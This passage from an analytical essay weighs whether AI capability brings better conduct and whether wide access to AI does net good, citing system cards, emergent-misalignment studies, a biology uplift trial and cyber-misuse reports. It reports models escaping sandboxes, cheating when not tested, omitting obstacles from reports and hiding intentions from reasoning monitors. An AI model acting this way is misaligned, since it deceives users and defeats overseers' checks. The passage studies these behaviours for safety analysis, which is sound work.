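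| Model | Used files or passwords outside the sandbox | Office work (AA-Briefcase) | Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos/Fable 5.1 | 21% | 61.5% | 17.9% | 32.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 61.2% | 21.3% | 45.5% |
| Mythos/Fable 5.2 | 3.1% | 66.1% | 41.3% | 49.1% |

Opus 5.5 was about as good as Fable 5.1 at office work and only slightly better at freelance projects, but its escape rate was less than a sixth of Mythos 5.1's. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects, with nearly the same escape rate. Judging by the freelance scores and escape rates, capability has little to do with escaping.

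The coding results are evidence against this, because Opus 5.5 was much better at coding than Fable 5.1, and the models that coded better escaped less. Perhaps skill at coding includes respecting the limits of the system one is working on. Three models are too few to settle the matter, and any two models differ in many ways besides their conduct training.

### Emergent misalignment

A better experiment starts with a single model and changes only its training. Betley and colleagues did this and found that a small amount of training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

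*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained the model further on risky financial data and then scored its general behaviour. They also tried to repair the damage by "steering". A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and the researchers had found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to honesty. They used two slightly different methods to shift the retrained model's numbers in that direction while it was running.

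| | Original model | After training on risky financial data | Same model, steered towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% or 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 or 60.6 |
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% or 74.6% |

The model had 70 billion parameters throughout, so a rule that predicts conduct from size would have predicted no change at all.

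The steering results make it unlikely that the retrained model gave bad answers because the financial data had made it less able. The researchers took the honesty direction from the original model, and it still worked in the retrained one. Steering taught the model nothing new, yet made it more honest than it had been at the start, so the model must still have had the ability to answer honestly and was not using it.

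This result adds to Dung's point that training can aim a skilled system at more or less any goal. Training the model on one subject changed its behaviour on many others, so training can also produce conduct that developers never aimed at. The result also complicates Heylighen's hope that language models absorb human values from human writing. They may well absorb them, but training on some bad financial data damaged those values in this model.

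Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that a retrained model misbehaves much more on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from how the model represented each question before the harmful training. They also found that the training changed the model's internal representations of the training examples and the test questions in substantially overlapping ways. The model doesn't seem to store a narrow lesson separately from the rest of what it does.

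Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach the narrow task without the side effects by varying how fast the model learned at different stages. They found no schedule that taught the task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved.

If bad behaviour in one area spreads to others, good behaviour may spread too. Steering the Llama model towards honesty alone removed 40% to 50% of its misaligned answers. This links one kind of good conduct to another, but it doesn't link either to capability.

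### Conduct in the newest models

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how the model did in safety tests. Readers can use the newest cards to check whether conduct has improved as capability has grown.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

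The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, were less encouraging. It was clearly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work. But its conduct did not improve to match. OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that measure work as agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

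The models had information about these obstacles, so they could presumably have reported them. Making the models more capable would not obviously fix this kind of omission.

Both new models were also initially worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse. thezvi thinks the unchanged alignment scores mean the models are falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve.

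The evidence from Anthropic's recent models is also mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, as we would expect if greater capability improved conduct. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than an Opus model on overall misaligned behaviour. The escape rate then fell from 21% to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi noticed that this model did somewhat worse on harmful requests, though not enough to worry him.

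This mixed record doesn't rule out a small benefit from capability, but it fits better with the idea that conduct depends on what developers work on. In a statement about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it is removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour and expanding its alignment training. It also says reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, gets harder to reduce as models advance. If capability improved conduct by itself, reducing it should be getting easier.

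### Models that recognise a test

These results all come from tests, and the newest models often realise they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic measured this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings reviewed the test transcripts, and a judge then scored whether the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice. This happened in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse.

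An outside experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, and sometimes told them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that message, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

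peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, it creates a problem for anyone who is tracking conduct over time. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a share $q$ of its tests, the measured rate is

$$m = 0.07\,q + 0.34\,(1-q).$$

A model that never recognises tests would have a measured cheating rate of 34%. A model that cheats just as often in ordinary use but recognises 90% of tests would have a measured rate of about 10%. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so measured cheating could fall from one generation to the next while everyday behaviour stayed the same.

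peralice's other results show signs of this. On tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with weak scoring, and in some solutions it misreported the numbers its own code used. peralice's impression is that the two models lie and exploit weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is better mainly at avoiding traps it can recognise.

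Test awareness can't explain every improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same awareness scores, 36% and 35%, but their sandbox escape rates were 3.3% and 21%. The scores come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but something other than awareness probably made Opus 5.5 better behaved.

Rare behaviour is hard to detect even in a model that never recognises a test. Suppose a model completes $n$ test tasks without a single serious incident. The highest incident rate $p$ that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

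$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean record over 54,000 test tasks is compatible with a rate of one serious incident in 18,000 tasks. If people then gave the model ten million tasks a day, that rate would mean more than 500 serious incidents daily. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble what people ask for, and nobody can be sure of that with a new model.

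### Using capability to improve conduct

The best argument for a connection between capability and good conduct is that capable systems can help make AI better behaved. They already do some of the checking. By cheema's reading, a model scored Mythos 5.2's transcripts for test awareness. AI could also speed up alignment research, as it already does for other AI research. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that AI was making Anthropic's AI research and development about 1.9 times as fast, as thezvi reports.

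Capability could improve conduct in this way, which could matter a great deal in practice. If each generation of models helps correct the next, conduct could improve along with capability, and later researchers would find a strong correlation between the two.

People would still choose the aim. A developer could assign AI agents to make a model less deceptive, but someone else could assign the same agents to make it more deceptive, and the work on emergent misalignment suggests that the second task would be easier.

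The agents' own behavior also matters. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model working as a researcher could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give misleading accounts of its experiments. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but still make later models less safe. GPT-6.2 Astra's habit of not mentioning obstacles is a mild example. If a research agent doesn't mention that half of its test data was missing, its colleagues may wrongly believe they have fixed a problem.

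Much stronger models may also be harder to correct, partly because the tools for checking them may work less well as they improve. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could hide their intentions from automated monitors that read this reasoning, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests. Agents trying to reduce deception need a way to measure it, and a system that could reliably fool the monitors would appear to need no correction.

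## Whether wide access to machine intelligence does good

A machine can help people without caring about them, as medicine does. So even if intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, giving everyone access to intelligent machines could do a great deal of good. Whether it does depends on how people use the machines, particularly how much damage the worst users can do.

### Andreessen's case for spreading AI

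The investor Marc Andreessen argues for the widest possible access in a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He says the best-supported finding in social science is that intelligence improves people's lives. More intelligent people tend to do better at school and work and to live longer, and he adds that they are better at raising children and resolving conflicts. Human intelligence also gave us medicine, engineering and art, and he estimates that it has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He expects AI to improve all these things further by adding to everyone's intelligence, and he calls spreading AI a moral obligation.

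He thinks greed will be the main reason access to machine intelligence spreads. A company that owns a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, which is why cars, radios and mobile phones became common after starting out expensive. He also wants open-source AI to spread freely.

Andreessen expects the good to come from the people who use AI, not from AI itself being good. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, with no goals of its own, and says it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He accepts that some people will use it badly, and this is the only one of the five dangers he discusses at length that he agrees is real. He says the police can use existing laws to prevent or prosecute crimes such as hacking, bank theft and terrorism. He adds that the same capabilities that help criminals can help people defend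 against them.

He considers a ban on AI hopeless because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, whereas plutonium is a rare material. He thinks only a world government that watched every computer could stop people from building it.

The evidence about intelligent people only partly supports his optimism. Some of the advantages he lists leave someone else worse off. If one of ten applicants for a job has a brilliant assistant, she will probably get the job, but if all ten have one, nine still won't get it. Better health is different, since one person's recovery doesn't make anyone else ill. Very able people have also usually spent years at school and at work, and have something to lose, while someone who rents the same ability for an afternoon may not.

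### Amodei on motive and ability

Amodei builds his argument on that difference. He agrees that a genius in everyone's pocket would create enormous value. But he repeats a warning the computer scientist Bill Joy gave 25 years earlier, that killing people on a huge scale takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner may have the motive, but he probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable personality, and is unlikely to want to, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo were exceptions, but none of their attacks used a contagious disease.

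Wide access to AI would break this link, because a malicious person would no longer need the ability. The share of people who have both is

$$P(\text{motive and ability}) = P(\text{motive}) \times P(\text{ability} \mid \text{motive}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder and one in 10,000 knows how. In a population of a billion, 1,000 people have the motive. If motive and ability are unrelated, we should expect 0.1 people to have both, or 0.01 if malicious people are a tenth as likely as others to have the ability. A machine that gives the ability to anyone who asks raises the number to 1,000 without making anyone more malicious.

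The negative correlation matters less here than it may seem. The studies of conscripts suggest that it is modest for violent crime. Even without it, the number of dangerous people in this example rises 10,000-fold. We have been protected mainly because very few people know how to kill on that scale.

Amodei argues that a model could give a terrorist practical know-how that search engines never supplied, contrary to sceptics who said that everything it could tell them was already on Google. He says a model could guide an average person through a long process, as technical support guides someone through a computer problem. In reply to the objection that models helped only with theory, he cites Anthropic's measurements, which by mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

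He thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that malicious people may not use what is available. Violent loners are often irrational, and a plague may not appeal to them. It could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies many such people have. An attack could also take months, and most of them may lack the patience even with an AI to help.

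Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can change for no apparent reason, and organised terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But the chances add up over millions of people and several years, so even a very rare motive could lead to an attack.

There is some evidence that violent groups use the tools available to them. The Decoder mentions a study of terrorist groups that got around the restrictions on commercial chatbots to plan attacks. That falls well short of making a biological weapon. The objection is still a good reason to expect fewer attacks than the number of malicious people would suggest, though it gives little reason to expect none.

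### A billion users

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a billion people use AI for a year and each gains $1,000 from it. One user in a million is malicious, and 1% of malicious users carry out an attack they couldn't have managed without AI.

The users gain $1 trillion in total. Ten of the 1,000 malicious users succeed. If each of them does $100 billion of harm, the total harm is also $1 trillion, which cancels the gain even though only one user in a million is malicious.

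Let $N$ be the number of users, $g$ the gain for each one, $m$ the share who are malicious, $s$ the share of those who succeed, and $H$ the harm from each success. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = N\,(g - m\,s\,H),$$

which is zero when

$$H = \frac{g}{m\,s} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{10^{-6} \times 10^{-2}} = \$100 \text{ billion}.$$

The gain and the harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, so that number doesn't affect this threshold. Restricting access therefore changes the balance only if it excludes people or uses that are more dangerous than average.

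The result depends heavily on the worst thing a user can do. The table shows the net benefit for three sizes of attack, with no defence and with defences that stop 90% or 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Harm per successful attack | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | +$990 billion | +$999 billion | +$999.9 billion |
| $100 billion | 0 | +$900 billion | +$990 billion |
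| $10 trillion | −$99 trillion | −$9 trillion | 0 |

Andreessen's argument works well if the worst that users can do is steal or destroy $1 billion. Wide access is then clearly worthwhile, and defence hardly matters. The bottom row is closer to what worries Amodei, who thinks a biological attack could kill millions. At an assumed $10 million per life, an attack that killed one million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and defences would have to stop 99% of attacks for society to break even.

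Some risk also remains in the bottom right corner, despite the zero. With defences that good, we would expect 0.1 successful attacks a year, so the chance of at least one in a given year is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%. No attack would succeed in about nine years out of ten, and many people would reasonably conclude that wide access was safe.

A sum like this treats $1,000 for each of a billion people as making up for a million deaths, which many moral views would reject. It also ignores AI's help in preventing attacks by people who don't use AI. And nobody knows $m$ or $s$ to within a factor of ten, so an estimate of their product could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Evidence about what people can do with AI helps to narrow down at least $s$.

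### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gives laboratory skills to people who lack them. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

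Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main outcome, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling, the lower of Amodei's two figures, but not a tripling.

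AI users did get further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

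This seems to conflict with the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which says that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. Both could be true if AI helps people more with single tasks than with a whole procedure, which is roughly what the trial found.

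The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but much less so about current ones, because a more capable model should give wrong sequences and wrong materials less often. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that today's models can assist with more. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 would be more informative than further argument about the old one.

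### Hacking and crime

In cybersecurity, AI ability has grown so quickly that results from early 2026 are already out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into one, a small network with weak defenses. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI and outside experts then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, and deliberately left no way into it.

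Two OpenAI models got in anyway, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier tests of this kind.

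The test left out several obstacles that a criminal would face. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software protected the network, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models start with more access than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

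The test therefore shows that the ability exists and is cheap, but not whether malicious people are using such ability. AI companies' reports on misuse offer some evidence about that. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned, and the company can't count the malicious users it failed to notice, so we can't use the number to work out what share of users are malicious.

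Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Its main finding about hacking is close to what Amodei predicted. A political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals seeking money and a state spy each kept up attacks on many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work in part of the operation.

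In one of the weapons cases, by contrast, a group in Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, since within hours its members asked Claude to work out why. In this case and three others like it, the users already had weapons expertise and hardware. AI mainly saved them labour rather than giving novices new abilities, so these cases support Amodei's secondary worry that experts could do more damage, rather than his main one about loners.

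Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that bad actors usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with other companies' models. Scammers may also benefit from people's readiness to trust a machine that seems intelligent, since the victim of a fake dating profile may never learn what is writing the messages.

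The documented misuse so far includes no catastrophe, and its harm belongs mostly in the top row of the table, where wide access comes out well ahead. But the people responsible were using models that companies had restricted and that were weaker than the best ones now available. Anthropic found only one case of this misuse on its most capable class of models, in which someone was trying to copy a model.

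### Defence and benefits

Andreessen's second remedy was to use AI for defence, and there is now good evidence that this can work in software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Computers can check every step of these proofs. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs.

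Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them within stated limits. A program that accepts any 64-bit number has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, and testing a billion every second would take almost 600 years. People have known about this advantage of proofs for decades, but proofs usually required too much work to be practical. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware.

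One of the new proofs, though, shows only that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. It wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. AI can also help with the mistakes people make when setting up systems. AISI staff used advanced models to search for such mistakes in a version of its own research platform, and in two weeks they found and fixed several real problems.

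AI helps attackers too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuilt the software until it went undetected. Defenders could once slow such a group by learning to recognise its tools, but this now slows it much less. Defenders can still examine and repair their own systems before anyone attacks, an advantage intruders usually lack.

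Amodei also thinks that defence might keep up in cybersecurity, but he is less hopeful about biology. A disease spreads by itself, but defending against it requires people to detect it, produce vaccines and treat huge numbers of patients very quickly. Better air filtration and faster vaccine development would help. Until they arrive, he expects society to rely mainly on preventing attacks. In terms of the table, AI-assisted defence is weaker where the worst act could be larger, which is the opposite of what would support Andreessen's argument.

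AI also has benefits, and some of the best measured are in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

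The trial is a weak argument for universal access, though. The women benefited because a hospital had a specialised system and trained staff. They didn't need a general-purpose model at home, let alone one that would help with anything. A country could offer AI-supported screening to every woman while tightly limiting a few dangerous uses of AI.

### Why a model is not a neutral tool

Engineers can train an AI model to help a student with chemistry and refuse to help a poisoner, which they can't do with a rock. Andreessen leaves out this important difference when he puts AI in the same category as fire and rocks, which people can use to cook and build or to burn and bludgeon. When OpenAI tested its models on jailbreaks that ask for forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

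A machine that refuses some orders partly restores the protection that Amodei fears losing, even if it doesn't care about anyone. In the past, a would-be poisoner who knew no chemistry had to find a chemist, and most chemists would have refused to help. Amodei makes a similar point about dictators, who have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point. A machine that obeys everyone would let the poisoner and the dictator act without these people's help.

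This resistance is imperfect. It comes from training, which shapes a model's conduct largely independently of its capability. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. The British government's account of AISI's work says that testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

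Companies therefore add other safeguards. Anthropic runs a separate program to detect and block answers related to biological weapons. OpenAI looks for suspicious activity across a user's conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts that seem risky. If a model refused 91.5% of bad requests and a separate filter caught 90% of the rest, 0.85% of all bad requests would get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because a request that gets past one safeguard is more likely than average to get past another.

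Amodei says that such filters make up nearly 5% of the cost of answering users for some of Anthropic's models. He worries that competition will tempt companies to drop them, because a company that does so keeps all the savings while the danger falls on everyone. He therefore thinks governments may eventually have to require them.

Safeguards also burden honest users. A security researcher and a burglar may ask nearly the same question, and a model that refuses both fails to help the researcher. Even so, narrow restrictions can easily be worthwhile. In the middle row of the table, wide access without defences brought no net benefit. Suppose safeguards reduced everyone's gain by 1% and stopped 90% of successful attacks. The gain would then be $990 billion and the harm $100 billion, leaving a net benefit of $890 billion.

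Andreessen's deeper objection is to who chooses the restrictions. He expects people to control almost everything through AI, and he fears that a small group of like-minded people will decide what it may say. He predicts from his experience with social media that any system for blocking terrible content will grow until it blocks opinions that officials and activists dislike. But he accepts that practically every society forbids some things, such as incitement to violence. Help with killing thousands of people surely belongs among them. His objection is much stronger against broad rules about acceptable opinion than against a ban on a short list of catastrophic uses.

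Keeping powerful AI from the public would also still leave it available to governments and other large organisations. Amodei thinks we should probably worry substantially more about them using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to destroy. If only a few organisations had the best systems, nobody else could defend against them. This is a good reason for wide access, and it is compatible with refusing to help anyone create a plague.

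### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a developer can restrict the use of a model depends on how people access it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps it on its own computers and users send it requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them privately.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the benefits and risks of publishing a model's parameters. People who run the model themselves don't have to send their data to a company. They can adapt it to their own work, and nobody can change it or take it away. Researchers can study its internal workings, and some safety research depends on this. But after release, the developer can never again monitor how people use the model, ban a user or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Nor can it make people run their copies with external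 filters, and anyone with the parameters can often undo refusal training easily.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in place | Users can often remove it |
| Filters and monitoring | The developer controls them | Each user decides |
| Response to misuse | Ban the account, improve the safeguards | None that reaches existing copies |
| Users' privacy and independence | Depend on the developer | Under the user's control |

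The people in Anthropic's cases all misused a hosted model, so hosting doesn't prevent misuse, but it did let the company notice them, ban them and warn others. A hosted model's safeguards protect the public less when people have alternatives, such as a similar model that is freely available without them. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that didn't need Claude, and a Chinese user who was writing software to plan attacks on air defences ran a private model alongside Claude.

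AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as the best hosted models had been four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attempt on one simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. AISI expects that open-weight models could match the hacking ability of the new OpenAI models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg.

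Before publishing a model's parameters, a developer can try to remove harmful knowledge from the model so that there is less for anyone to unlock. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it published in November 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

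The score rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the increase. A likely reason is that hacking draws on general skill with software. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Developers can leave out training on attacks, but leaving out programming as well would make the model far less useful.

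Moonshot also seems to have lost little by the removal. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of ability in early December. Other developers could therefore take the same precaution without falling behind.

Removing knowledge may work better where the dangerous material is more specialised. AISI studied open-weight models that work with proteins and found that filtering their training data was effective and left other abilities largely intact. But someone with the parameters and the missing material may be able to restore the knowledge by training the model further. That takes more skill than asking a question, so it excludes some of the unskilled people Amodei worries about most.

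Developers can also delay publication while defenders use the strongest hosted models to find and repair weaknesses. In the earlier example, a six-month delay would cost users $500 billion in lost benefits. If each successful attack did $100 billion of harm, the delay would have to prevent more than five attacks to be worth it. If an attack could do $10 trillion of harm, lowering the chance of a single attack by more than five percentage points would justify the delay. Developers could reasonably release a model that is good mainly at writing and translation to everyone at once, but they would need much stronger evidence of safety before publishing the parameters of a model that could help a novice make a contagious disease.
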